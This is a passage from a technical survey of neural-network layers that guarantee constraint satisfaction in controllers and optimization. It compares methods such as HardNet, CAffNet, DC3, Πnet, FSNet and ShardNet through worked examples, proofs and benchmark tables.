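- second-order cone limits, such as a friction limit that keeps the sideways force on a foot below a fixed multiple of the downward force;
- linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix with entries affine in u to have no negative eigenvalues.

The method of Tordesillas and colleagues added 8 milliseconds to the network's running time when imposing 1,000 quadratic constraints on an output with 1,000 components. It added about 12 milliseconds when imposing a matrix inequality with 300 × 300 matrices on 10,000 components. On trajectory-planning problems, it ran between 20 and 7,468 times faster than the alternatives and produced close to optimal trajectories. They also used it to enforce actuator limits on a walking controller for a four-legged robot, in simulation and on the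 real robot.

Before training, their method solves a series of linear programs to remove redundant constraints and find any equalities, including those implied by pairs of inequalities. It then expresses the output in coordinates that satisfy the equalities automatically and looks for an interior point. Using these coordinates is safer than the slack-generator approach, where the network predicts some outputs and an equation determines the rest. In Min and Azizan's example, x·u₁ + (x − 1)·u₂ = 1, the equation fixes u₂ at x = 0 and u₁ at x = 1, so the network cannot predict the same component at every input.

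RAYEN finds its interior point p once, for a fixed set. When the limits change with x, p may have to change too. In the running example no fixed p works, for the same reason that SMLE could not use constant bounds there. Konstantinov and Utkin show that the formula still applies, because inserting the measured x into joint limits on x and u leaves ordinary limits on u. The engineer needs a rule p(x) that is strictly inside F(x) everywhere in D, and such a rule is already a safe controller. For c = 1, p(x) = −0.35x works. If the limits are convex in x and u together and D is a polytope with few vertices, the engineer can find an interior action at each vertex and interpolate between them. Otherwise the layer has to search for an interior point at every input, which removes the advantage of a closed formula.

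### HardNet

HardNet does not need an interior point. It takes limits in the two-sided form

b_l(x) ≤ A(x)u ≤ b_u(x),

with −∞ or ∞ where a limit has only one side, and returns

u = z + A⁺[max(0, b_l − Az) − max(0, Az − b_u)],

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A and the max applies entry by entry. Since AA⁺ is the identity, multiplying both sides by A shows what the layer does to each row. It moves a violated row exactly to its limit and leaves the value of a satisfied row unchanged.

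For the generators, with the rows u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10 and u₂ ≥ 6, the layer changes a raw output of (7, 7) to (3, 7). The raw output already satisfies the second row, so the layer keeps u₂ at 7 and reduces only u₁. Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection because the output moves parallel to the boundaries of the limits it already meets. The output moves by 4, although the nearest feasible point is only about 3.2 away.

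The matrix AAᵀ has an inverse only if A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so A can have at most as many rows as there are outputs. This condition must hold at every x in D, and the layer can make larger corrections than necessary where A comes close to violating it. Suppose the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), both with upper limits only, and the raw output exceeds only the second limit, by 1. The layer lowers the second action by 10 to keep the first row's value unchanged, although a step of length 1 in another direction would satisfy both limits.

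If the rows are dependent, the guarantee fails. Write the running example with the actuator limit and the next-state limit as separate rows. At x = 1 they are

−0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5 and −2.2 ≤ u ≤ −0.2,

so A is a column of two ones. AAᵀ has no inverse, but the general pseudoinverse still exists and equals (½, ½). A raw output of 0.3 meets the first row and exceeds the second by 0.5. The layer subtracts half of that and returns 0.05, although the largest allowed action is −0.2. The next state is 1.25. Each further application of the layer halves the remaining excess, so a finite number of repetitions never removes it.

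In this example an engineer can merge the two rows into one interval, but this is usually impossible when there are several actions and more limits than actions.

### CAffNet

CAffNet handles any number of affine limits A(x)u ≤ b(x), dependent or not. It returns the raw output if that is feasible. Otherwise it goes through every subset S of the limits with at most as many members as there are outputs, and for each one it computes a candidate that tries to meet those limits with equality:

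u_S = z − A_S⁺(A_S z − b_S) + (I − A_S⁺A_S)w.

Here A_S and b_S contain the rows in S, and w is the output of a second trainable network. The layer discards every candidate that violates any limit and returns the remaining one closest to z.

At x = 1, the running example has the four limits u ≤ 0.5, −u ≤ 0.5, u ≤ −0.2 and −u ≤ 2.2. With one output, each subset contains one limit, and the candidates are 0.5, −0.5, −0.2 and −2.2. Only −0.5 and −0.2 are feasible, and −0.2 is closer to the raw output of 0.3.

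The three generator limits are too many for HardNet, since there are only two outputs. For a raw output of (7, 7) and w = 0, the candidates are:

| Limits met with equality | Candidate | Feasible | Distance from (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ = 10 | (5, 5) | no | – |
| u₂ = 6 | (7, 6) | no | – |
| u₁ = 0 | (0, 7) | yes | 7.0 |
| u₁ + u₂ = 10 and u₂ = 6 | (4, 6) | yes | 3.2 |
| u₁ + u₂ = 10 and u₁ = 0 | (0, 10) | yes | 7.6 |
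| u₂ = 6 and u₁ = 0 | (0, 6) | yes | 7.1 |

Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate is always feasible if the feasible set is non-empty. Every non-empty polyhedron has a minimal face, which is a corner if the polyhedron has corners, and otherwise a line, a plane or something larger. Setting some subset of the limits to equality defines this face. The subset never needs more limits than there are outputs, so the enumeration includes it. Every solution of its equations lies on the face and is therefore feasible, whatever z and w are.

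The feasibility test needs a tolerance because a correct candidate lies exactly on some of its limits, where a rounding error can make it fail the test. Tightening the limits by the tolerance beforehand preserves the guarantee for the original limits.

#### The trainable term

If the equations for a subset have many solutions, the term with w determines which one is used. The matrix I − A_S⁺A_S keeps only the part of w that leaves the chosen limits at equality. With w = 0, each candidate is the solution nearest to z. The layer then returns the feasible point nearest to z, because that point is the orthogonal projection of z onto the limits that hold with equality there.

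Changing w can move the layer's output to a different point on the same face, but only within limits. For example, if the raw output for the generators is (4, 8), the layer returns (3, 7) when w = 0. With w = (−2t, 0), the candidate for the shared line moves to (3 − t, 7 + t), and the layer returns it as long as t is below 1, because it is still the closest candidate. At t = 1 the candidate is at (2, 8), exactly as far from the raw output as the corner (4, 6). Beyond that, the corner is closer and the layer returns it instead, so a slight change in the network's outputs can make the action jump by about 2.8 megawatts.

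#### The number of subsets

With m limits and n outputs (n ≤ m), the layer has to consider

C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

subsets. For 20 limits and 4 outputs this is 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,195. A graphics processor can compute that many small candidates in parallel, and if A does not depend on x, a program can compute the pseudoinverses in advance. Power dispatch is out of reach. The 118-bus grid from the preventive-learning experiments has about 410 one-sided limits on lines and generators and 18 free outputs, which gives about 10³¹ subsets.

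The follow-up *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAffNet-Lite, which keeps only subsets with one member or the maximum number. The paper describes the saving as a change from exponential to polynomial growth. This overstates the saving, because for a fixed number of outputs the full count also grows polynomially, with the same exponent. With 20 limits and 4 outputs, 4,865 subsets remain, about a fifth fewer than in the full version. With two outputs, CAffNet-Lite leaves out no subsets.

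Unless the limits are all independent, the reduced version also requires the feasible set to have a corner, a condition that Zhao and colleagues do not state. Suppose there are three actions with limits u₁ ≤ 0, u₂ ≤ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10, and u₃ is free. For the raw output (5, 5, 0) and w = 0, the three single-limit candidates each violate at least one limit. The only other candidate comes from treating all three limits as equalities, which cannot all hold, and the result, (3.3, 3.3, 0), is also infeasible. The full version would find (0, 0, 0) from the first two limits. Upper and lower limits on every action, which real actuators have, guarantee a corner.

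### What the approximation theorems promise

An output layer could satisfy every constraint by always returning the same safe action, so researchers want to know what the layer prevents a network from learning. Preventive learning relied on the fact that large enough plain networks can approximate any continuous function on D, a property called universal approximation. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet retains this property for targets that satisfy the constraints. If the raw network is within ε of such a target, the output of the layer is within

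(1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖)·ε.

The proof uses the fact that the target meets every limit. The raw output can therefore violate a limit only to the extent that it differs from the target, and the correction is at most a fixed factor times that difference. If D is closed and bounded and A is continuous with full row rank, this factor has a finite maximum over D, but it can still be large. For the nearly parallel rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), it is about 41.

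The factor is 1 for projection onto the nearest point of a convex set, because it never moves an output further from any feasible target. Min and Azizan use this to extend the result to general convex constraints, but their layer then has to run an optimization solver.

Zhao and colleagues state the same property for CAffNet, but their proof has a gap. The straight line from z to the target crosses a limit, and they assume that the layer's output is at least as close to z as the candidate for that limit. That candidate may be infeasible, like (5, 5) in the table above, where the layer's output (4, 6) is further from z. The theorem still holds, because with w = 0 the layer returns the nearest feasible point and the argument for convex sets applies.

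These theorems are weaker than they seem. If every feasible set in D has a nonempty interior, any layer that leaves feasible outputs unchanged has this approximation property. One can shift the target slightly towards the interior and choose a network close enough to the shifted target that its outputs are already feasible, so the layer never changes them. The theorems also establish only that a suitable network exists, not how large it must be or whether training will find it. A network that closely approximates the target's actions at individual states can still have a high cost over a whole trajectory.

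### Control experiments

HardNet's experiment with the wheeled vehicle and two obstacles uses barrier functions, which measure how far the vehicle is from danger. These functions turn the requirement to stay clear of each obstacle into one affine limit on the action. The network adds a correction to the output of a simple controller that ignores the obstacles. The run times are totals for the test set.

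| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program at each step | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Network without constraints | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 ms |
| Network with a penalty | 480 | 6.92 | 0.22 ms |
| DC3, an iterative correction layer | 480 | 6.86 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet has no constraint violations, and its trajectory cost is 8% higher than the penalty network's. Its cost is 45% lower than the quadratic program's, but that difference is due more to the training than to the layer. HardNet's network trains on the cost of whole trajectories, while the quadratic program stays as close as possible to the simple controller at each moment. Training HardNet took 370 minutes, compared with 256 for the plain network.

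In a second test, Min and Azizan trained networks to solve optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. HardNet met all the constraints. Its average objective was −14.10 and it took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with −14.28 and 1,182 milliseconds for the solver. The problems had as many constraints as outputs, which is the most that HardNet's formula can handle.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately exceed that number in their experiments with CAffNet. The wheeled vehicle now has three polygonal obstacles and limits on its position, heading, and two commands (speed and turning rate), which together make 13 limits on two outputs. They compare CAffNet with a penalty network and with HardNet, which is used here outside its conditions.

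| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a penalty | 438,000 | 0.130 | 43 ms |
| HardNet with a penalty | 451,000 | 0.131 | 1,159 ms |
| CAffNet | 862,000 | 0 | 1,563 ms |

The vehicles under the other two controllers hit obstacles, and HardNet's layer reduced violations no more than the penalty alone did. CAffNet reached the neighbourhood of the goal without a violation. Its cost was nearly twice as high, with a standard deviation of 229,000 over five runs. Part of the extra cost probably comes from driving around the obstacles.

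Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the layer only after training. The vehicle then got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. It stayed safe, as guaranteed, but the result supports training the network with the layer in place.

This test does not really need CAffNet, however. The obstacle limits depend on the vehicle's position, which responds immediately only to speed. Each of the 13 limits therefore involves only speed or only turning rate, so the feasible set is a rectangle. Clamping the two commands separately would give the nearest feasible action with a few comparisons. Clamping would also work for another of the paper's tests, which fits a function with a single output.

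The third test does need the enumeration. It has 5 outputs, 5 inequalities and 3 equalities, each of which counts as two inequalities, so there are 1,023 subsets. CAffNet met every constraint and came close to the solver's average objective (−0.343 against −0.349), while HardNet violated nearly all the equalities. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, compared with 26 seconds for the solver and 0.002 seconds for HardNet. CAffNet-Lite gave the same results in about 45% less time. A version with a transformer in place of the ordinary network also met the constraints, but its average objective was worse, at −0.158.

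### When no action is allowed

All these layers assume that F(x) is non-empty, and ensuring this is arguably the difficult part. At x = 3 in the running example with c = 3, CAffNet finds no feasible candidate and returns no output. A layer built like HardNet with the two dependent rows instead turns a raw output of 0 into −0.3, half of the −0.6 that the next-state limit requires, without signalling an error. CAffNet's failure is preferable because the software can detect it and switch to a fallback.

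The objection applies more to the task than to the layer, since no other controller could meet the limits at x = 3 either. Before deployment, the engineer can also check whether every input in D has an allowed action by computing the largest tightening rate Δ from preventive learning, which is at least zero exactly when this condition holds. The check is easier for HardNet. When A has full row rank, Au can take any value, so F(x) is non-empty exactly when b_l(x) ≤ b_u(x) in every row.

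Some systems always have an action that satisfies all their limits from any safe state. The vehicle in the CAffNet experiment, for example, can stop instantly and stand still. A vehicle with momentum can't rely on this because it takes time to stop. In the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues assume a valid barrier function, and when there are several, they also require that some action satisfy all the resulting limits at once.

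D therefore still matters, because someone has to prove that F(x) is non-empty for every x in D. Zhao and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only the constraints the designer wrote down, and does not show that they are complete or that the system model is accurate.

### Continuous but not smooth

With a projection layer, the controller's derivative can jump where limits become active. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, point out that the controller is still locally Lipschitz, so its output changes at a bounded rate near each state. They see a trade-off between smoothness and hard constraints. Smooth controllers help to avoid chattering, the rapid switching of commands in digital systems, and some design methods need the controller's derivatives.

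They also construct a controller that is smooth and satisfies any number of affine limits, provided some action meets all of them strictly. It returns the action that minimizes

Σᵢ (‖aᵢ‖² + ‖u‖²) / (2(bᵢ − aᵢ·u)).

Each term grows without bound as u approaches its limit, so the minimum stays inside the feasible set. In the running example at x = 1, the minimum is at about −0.34, near the middle of the allowed interval. With more than one limit, the minimum generally has no closed formula, and Mestres and colleagues train a network to approximate it. The network takes the coefficients of the limits, rather than the state, as inputs, so one network works for every system with the same number of actions and limits. The approximation can violate the limits, and adding a HardNet layer restores the guarantee but also brings back the kinks.

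The kinks are harmless for most controllers, because a locally Lipschitz controller is enough to give the system a unique trajectory from each starting state, at least for a while. The best controller often has kinks anyway. In the running example with c = 1, the safe action that minimizes u² is zero up to x = 5/6 and 1 − 1.2x beyond that.

The trade-off is also less strict than it looks if the engineer knows a smooth interior rule p(x). The scaling layer has kinks because it takes the minimum over several limits, and a smooth function can replace that minimum. With r = z − p and sᵢ = aᵢ·r/(bᵢ − aᵢ·p), the layer

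u = p + r / (1 + Σᵢ max(0, sᵢ)^q)^(1/q)

satisfies every limit, because the denominator is never smaller than any sᵢ. For q = 8 it has seven continuous derivatives if the network and the limits do. The price is a slight change to outputs that were already feasible. At x = 1 with p = −0.35, a raw output of −0.25 becomes −0.2505.

Jumps in the action are more serious than kinks. Even exact projection can produce them if, at some state, no action satisfies all the limits strictly. Take the limits x·u ≤ 0 and |u| ≤ 1 with a raw output of 1. The nearest allowed action is 0 for x above zero and 1 for x at or below zero. The coefficients change continuously and u = 0 is always allowed, but at x = 0 no action satisfies the first limit strictly. Mestres and colleagues note that controllers based on quadratic programs can also be discontinuous and need extra conditions to rule this out.

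CAffNet's output can jump even when the limits leave plenty of room, as the generator example showed. In the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds for a continuous-time system despite these jumps. At a jump, the system may switch between two actions so fast that it behaves as if the controller applied a weighted average of them. Both actions satisfy the affine limits, so any weighted average does too. An engineer can avoid these jumps by fixing w at zero, provided the feasible set varies continuously with x. The full version of CAffNet then returns the nearest feasible action, which changes continuously with the network's output.

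## Output layers that search for a feasible point

For constraints that the formulas in the previous section do not cover, a layer has to search for a feasible point step by step, and the search must stop in time for the controller to act. The guarantee therefore depends on what is known about the output when the search stops. A layer is exact if that output lies in the feasible set F(x). It has a tolerance guarantee if the output exceeds each limit by at most a known amount. Its guarantee is only asymptotic if the violation tends to zero as the number of steps grows, but has no known bound after a given number of steps.

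### Gradients through an optimization

The most direct layer passes the projection problem to a solver, which finds the point of F(x) closest to the raw output z. Training also requires the derivative of that point with respect to z, which ordinary solvers don't supply. In 2017, Amos and Kolter's OptNet computed this derivative for quadratic programs by differentiating the problem's optimality conditions. Agrawal and colleagues extended the idea to a wide class of convex problems in 2019 with the software package cvxpylayers.

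Take the two generators with the shared limit u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10 and a raw output of (7, 5), which the projection moves to (6, 4). With a = (1, 1) and a multiplier λ, the solution satisfies

u + λa = z and a·u = 10.

Small changes then satisfy the linear system du + a·dλ = dz and a·du = 0, whose solution is du = dz − a(a·dz)/‖a‖². Raising the first raw output by 0.1 therefore raises u₁ by 0.05 and lowers u₂ by 0.05. This calculation, called implicit differentiation, needs only the solution, not the steps that led to it. The alternative, unrolling, takes more memory because it stores every solver step and applies the chain rule to all of them.

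An error in the gradient can slow down training, but it can't break a constraint, because the projection still runs afterwards. *ΠNET* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes its layer as a special case of this approach, built for speed.

### DC3 and the fixed number of steps

DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) avoids the solver. The network predicts some of the outputs, and the equality constraints determine the rest. The layer then takes gradient steps that reduce the violation of the inequalities while keeping the equalities satisfied.

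Suppose the two generators must deliver exactly 10 megawatts in total and the second must produce at least 6. If the network predicts u₁ = 7, the equality gives u₂ = 3, which is 3 megawatts too low. The squared violation is (u₁ − 4)², so each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies the shortfall by 0.8. The shortfall is still 0.32 megawatts after ten steps, DC3's default number, and about 0.00004 megawatts after 50.

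A step size of 0.5 would remove this violation in one step, but with many limits no single step size suits them all, and one that is too large makes the violation grow. Grontas and colleagues found that DC3 diverged with its default settings on problems with 1,000 variables, and they had to reduce the correction step size to 10⁻⁸ before the network could learn.

A fixed number of steps does not guarantee feasibility, because the remaining violation depends on the starting point. Ten steps reduce a shortfall of 3 to 0.32, but a shortfall of 3,000 only to about 320. The result therefore has no bound unless the raw output is bounded at every x in D. Min and Azizan add that DC3's convergence guarantees cover only linear constraints. In their earlier test with two obstacles, DC3 did barely better than a penalty.

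### Πnet: splitting the set in two

Πnet computes the projection onto a convex set by working with two simpler sets. Suppose the constraints are

Eu = q and l ≤ Cu ≤ h,

where any of these quantities may depend on x. Πnet introduces an extra vector v = Cu and defines two sets of pairs (u, v):

A = {(u, v) : Eu = q, Cu = v} and K = {(u, v) : l ≤ v ≤ h}.

The set A is defined only by equalities, so projecting onto it takes a matrix multiplication. K is a box, so projecting onto it clamps each component. If a pair lies in both sets, its u satisfies every constraint. Limits on single components of u can go into K without an extra variable.

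Projecting onto A and K in turn would lead to a point in both sets, but generally not to the one nearest z. Πnet instead uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which carries a working point s from step to step:

1. Project s onto A and call the result p.
2. For the u part, compute (2p − s + 2σz)/(1 + 2σ). For the v part, compute 2p − s. Project the result onto K and call it t.
3. Replace s by s + ω(t − p).

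The number σ > 0 sets the weight of the raw output in step 2, and ω, between 0 and 2, sets the length of the move in step 3. After the final iteration, the layer returns the u part of p.

The three generator limits u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10, u₂ ≥ 6 and u₁ ≥ 0 need one extra variable, v = u₁ + u₂. For the raw output (7, 7), the nearest feasible point is (4, 6). With σ = 0.5, ω = 1 and s starting at (7, 7, 14), the layer produces:

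| Step | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 11.33 |
| 3 | 5.11 | 5.44 | 10.56 |
| 5 | 4.49 | 5.75 | 10.25 |
| 10 | 4.07 | 5.97 | 10.03 |
| 20 | 4.001 | 5.9994 | 10.0006 |

From step 3 on, each step removes a third of the remaining violation, so the output approaches (4, 6) but never satisfies the limits on u₂ and the sum.

Since p always lies in A, any equalities on u hold after every step, up to rounding. The inequalities hold only in the limit. Grontas and colleagues list constraint satisfaction by design as a benefit of the layer, but this describes the exact projection, which they acknowledge a finite number of steps only approximates. They prove convergence if some point of A lies in the relative interior of K, meaning that it satisfies the inequalities strictly. For flat-sided sets, any point common to A and K is enough, and the error shrinks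 at a geometric rate, as in the table. For other convex sets, such as cones, reaching an error of ε may take a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. They do not compute the constants in these rates, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

For training, Grontas and colleagues use the fact that the working point settles at a value s* that one more step leaves unchanged. If Φ stands for one full step, then s* = Φ(s*, z), and differentiating gives

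(I − ∂Φ/∂s) ds = (∂Φ/∂z) dz.

Backpropagation needs one linear solve with the transpose of the matrix on the left. An iterative method solves the system in up to 25 steps, each taking about as much computation as one step of the projection. The layer doesn't have to store its earlier steps. The matrix may be singular, in which case the gradient is only a heuristic.

The number of projection steps depends heavily on how the constraints are scaled. If one constraint is in watts and another in megawatts, the algorithm converges slowly. Πnet rescales the rows and columns of the constraint matrix beforehand and tunes σ on 150 sample inputs. On a benchmark with 1,000 variables, the tuned layer took 350 steps without rescaling and 50 with it.

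#### Tests against DC3 and solvers

The benchmark comes from the DC3 paper. Each problem has a non-convex objective with sine terms and linear constraints. The small version has 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large version has ten times as many of each. Grontas and colleagues counted an answer as correct if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and its objective value was at most 5% above the one found by the conventional solver IPOPT. They also tried JAXopt, a general-purpose solver library, as the projection layer. The table gives median times.

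| Method | Small, one problem | Small, 1,024 problems | Large, one problem | Large, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 1.9 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 25 ms |
| Πnet | 5.6 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 280 ms |
| JAXopt as the layer | 13 ms | 137 ms | 58 ms | 19 s |
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |

Πnet solved the vast majority of the test problems correctly. DC3 with ten correction steps was faster, but on the large problems its constraint violations and objective values were too high for practical use. With 50 steps, DC3 took 8.0 milliseconds on the small problems and 7.0 on the large ones, so it was no longer faster than Πnet on single problems. Using cvxpylayers as the projection on the small problems gave nearly the same objective value as Πnet and an average violation of 0.00005, but training took about ten minutes instead of four seconds.

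The paper gives IPOPT's median time on the small problems as 33 milliseconds in one table and 972 in another, so Πnet could be anywhere from 6 to 170 times faster.

A controller has to act before the next problem arrives, so the time to solve a single problem matters most. On a convex version of the benchmark, the solver OSQP takes 0.6 milliseconds for a small problem if it reuses work from earlier problems, while Πnet takes 5.5. With 1,000 variables, OSQP takes 60 milliseconds and Πnet takes 6.3. Grontas and colleagues conclude that Πnet is faster than the solver SCS on single large problems with cone constraints. Their figures support this only when SCS runs through a general modelling interface, where it takes 67 milliseconds compared with 12.2 for Πnet. Called directly, SCS takes 10.7 milliseconds. An engineer with a small convex control problem may therefore be better off using a solver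 than Πnet.

Training with the layer in place helps here too. After eight seconds of training, Πnet's average cost was 0.2% above the optimum, compared with 2.2% for a network trained with penalties, with the projection added only afterwards.

In a simple predictive-control example, the network had to steer a point towards a target outside the permitted square. All 1,000 test plans met the constraints to within 0.001, and their objective value was about 0.02% above the optimum. Grontas and colleagues also planned paths for fleets of up to 15 vehicles, with limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These plans do not guarantee that the vehicles avoid each other, because collision avoidance is not a convex constraint.

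### FSNet: reducing the total violation

Non-convex constraints call for a different search, because a non-convex set may have no projection that a program can compute reliably. Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, measure the total violation of inequalities g ≤ 0 and equalities h = 0 by

φ(u) = ‖h(x, u)‖² + ‖max(0, g(x, u))‖²

and reduce it by gradient descent, starting from the raw output. Unlike DC3, FSNet treats equalities and inequalities together. Any feasible point minimizes φ, and the starting point determines which one the search reaches. Implicit differentiation is therefore no use, because z does not appear in the conditions for a minimum. FSNet unrolls the steps instead. Its training loss is the cost of the final output plus a charge for the squared distance between the raw and final outputs, which keeps corrections small.

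The convergence theorem has two main conditions. φ must be L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. It must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition

‖∇φ(u)‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(u) − φ*)

for some μ > 0, where φ* is the smallest value of φ. The PŁ condition rules out places where the violation is large but the gradient is nearly zero, so the search can't get stuck. With step size 1/L, N steps then give

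φ(u_N) − φ* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᴺ · (φ(z) − φ*).

If a feasible point exists, φ* is zero, and the number of steps needed to reach a small threshold grows logarithmically as the threshold shrinks. FSNet can therefore guarantee a violation within a chosen tolerance if the user knows μ, L and a bound on the initial violation. Without them, its guarantee is asymptotic.

The PŁ condition always holds for affine limits with a non-empty feasible set. This follows from Hoffman's error bound, under which the distance to a polyhedron is at most a constant multiple of the violation. If only the right-hand sides depend on x, as in the running example, one value of μ works for every x in D. In the example with three generator limits, gradient descent also converges to (4, 6) and removes about 15% of the violation per step near the end.

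The condition can fail for non-convex limits. Suppose an obstacle requires |u| ≥ 1, written as 1 − u² ≤ 0. Then φ = (1 − u²)² inside the obstacle, and its gradient is zero at u = 0, where the violation is largest. A raw output of 0 never moves, and one close to 0 moves away slowly. Smoothness can also fail. For the limit p² + q² ≤ 1, φ grows with the fourth power of the distance, so no single L works on the whole plane. Clipping the raw output to a box can fix this, but it does not remove the zero gradient at the obstacle's centre.

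When no feasible action exists, the search settles at the point with the least total violation. In the running example with c = 3 and x = 3, the next-state limit requires u ≤ −0.6, but the actuator limit requires u ≥ −0.5. FSNet would return −0.55, which violates both limits. The software must check φ after the search to detect this.

Nguyen and Donti report objective values within 0.2% of the optimum on convex problems, much shorter run times than conventional solvers, and in some non-convex cases better solutions than the solver found. They also prove that, under further smoothness and boundedness assumptions, training approaches a point where the average loss has zero gradient, though this may not be the best network.

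### HardNet++: repeated linearization

Min and Azizan, with two co-authors, extended HardNet to non-linear constraints b_l ≤ c(u) ≤ b_u. The resulting layer, HardNet++, approximates the constraints near the current output by affine ones, applies a modified HardNet step, and repeats. If J is the matrix of derivatives of c at the current output and r is the vector of violations (positive above an upper limit, negative below a lower one), the step is

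u ← u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

With ε = 0 this is the original HardNet formula, which leaves the values of satisfied constraints unchanged. When constraints are curved, this can prevent the search from reaching a feasible point. Suppose a generator's outputs must satisfy p² + q² ≤ 1 and q ≥ −0.5, and the raw output is (3, 1.5). The second constraint already holds, so HardNet keeps q at 1.5. No point in the disc has q above 1, so the search never reaches the disc. The damping term εI lets q change somewhat, so the search can reach it. The term also keeps steps short, so that the affine approximation stays reasonable, and makes the matrix invertible regardless of the number of constraints.

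In the running example at x = 1, HardNet failed because the actuator limit and the next-state limit gave dependent rows. Starting from a raw output of 0.3, HardNet++ with ε = 1 removes a third of the excess over −0.2 at each step, so the output converges to −0.2 but never reaches it.

Its convergence theorem concerns V, half the sum of the squared violations, and requires that:

- V is L-smooth and satisfies the PŁ condition with constant μ;
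- c changes by at most G per unit change of u;
- ε is greater than L/2.

Each step then multiplies the gap between V and its minimum by at most 1 − 2μκ, where κ is the smaller of 1/ε − L/(2ε²) and 1/(ε + G²) − L/(2(ε + G²)²). On the path from 0.3 to −0.2, L = μ = 1 and G² = 2, so the factor is 4/9. Each step therefore shrinks the violation to at most two thirds of its previous value, which is the observed rate. As with FSNet, this gives a tolerance guarantee if the constants are known and an asymptotic guarantee otherwise.

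#### A non-linear predictive controller

Min and Azizan tested the layer on a wheeled vehicle that plans ten steps ahead around an elliptical obstacle. Each plan has 50 variables, 30 equalities for the vehicle's motion, and 50 inequalities for the actions and the obstacle. HardNet++ ran 500 iterations per plan. The table gives the average and then the largest value over 100 starting states, and it reports the excess in objective value relative to IPOPT.

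| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 1.4% / 18% | 13.6% / 122% | 24.8% / 123% |
| Error in the motion equations | 0.0013 / 0.058 | 0 / 0 | 0.0085 / 0.209 |
| Violation of action limits | 0.00009 / 0.010 | 0.00003 / 0.021 | 0.0003 / 0.109 |
| Violation of obstacle limit | 0.00004 / 0.006 | 0.0002 / 0.066 | 0.0002 / 0.045 |

HardNet++ has by far the lowest cost and the smallest worst-case inequality violations, but none of the three methods satisfies every constraint. The comparison also omits run times, which matter for a layer that solves a linear system 500 times.

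The error in the motion equations matters more than its size suggests. If a plan breaks these equations, the vehicle will not follow the planned positions, so a plan that clears the obstacle is weaker evidence that the real path will. Errors of up to 0.058 per step can also add up over ten steps. An engineer can avoid this problem by simulating the planned actions and checking the obstacle limit on the simulated path. DC3 satisfies the equations by construction.

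The theorem does not cover this experiment. Most of the motion equations contain the difference between two successive positions, which alone gives V a curvature of at least 2 in some direction. L is then at least 2, so ε would have to exceed 1, but the test used 0.3. The condition on ε is sufficient but not necessary, so the layer may converge anyway, as it does in the running example with ε = 0.3. The PŁ condition is also in doubt, because the gradient of the obstacle limit vanishes at the obstacle's centre, as in the example for FSNet.

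### ShardNet: choosing one polyhedron from several

For sets made up of several polyhedra, such as the ways past an obstacle on either side, Chung and Kousik propose ShardNet. The polyhedra may change with x, and the layer works as follows:

1. A base network computes the raw output.
2. A second network, the classifier, predicts the distance from the raw output to each polyhedron.
3. The layer turns each prediction into a score between 0 and 1. A polyhedron that already contains the raw output scores 0, and an empty one scores 1.
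4. A quadratic program projects the raw output onto the polyhedron with the lowest score.

If at least one polyhedron is non-empty at every x in D, the output always lies in the union, whatever the weights of both networks. The classifier does not need to be verified, because a wrong prediction only sends the output to a more distant polyhedron. For example, if the permitted actions are u ≤ −1 or u ≥ 1 and the raw output is 0.2, the nearest permitted action is 1. A poor classifier may choose −1, which is just as safe but probably performs worse. The action can also jump from one polyhedron to another when x changes slightly. The gradient passes only through the projection onto the chosen polyhedron, so it carries no information about whether another would be better.

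The guarantee is exact if the solver returns an exact solution to the quadratic program. Chung and Kousik object that iterative layers satisfy the constraints only to within a tolerance, but they trained their own layer with cvxpylayers, which also left a small average violation in the comparison with Πnet. A solver that identifies the active limits and then solves them as equations would be exact up to rounding.

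Rounding also affects the scores. In the first experiment, a non-empty polyhedron at predicted distance s gets the score 1/(1 + e^(−2.5(s − 2))) unless it contains the raw output. This score is below 1 in exact arithmetic, but single precision rounds it to 1 once s exceeds about 8.7. A distant polyhedron then has the same score as an empty one, and the layer may choose the empty one. Giving empty polyhedra an infinite score would prevent this.

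#### Control tests

Both control tests use a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets. In the first, the next state had to lie in a union of two polyhedra, and the controller was supposed to imitate the rule −2 × position − velocity as closely as the constraint allowed. An ordinary network with three hidden units reached a mean squared error of 0.000008 but often broke the constraint, because the rule does too. An earlier method that repairs a network after training made it satisfy the constraint but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet satisfied the constraint from the start, with an error of 0.3. ShardNet also used a classifier and a solver, so the networks were not equally powerful.

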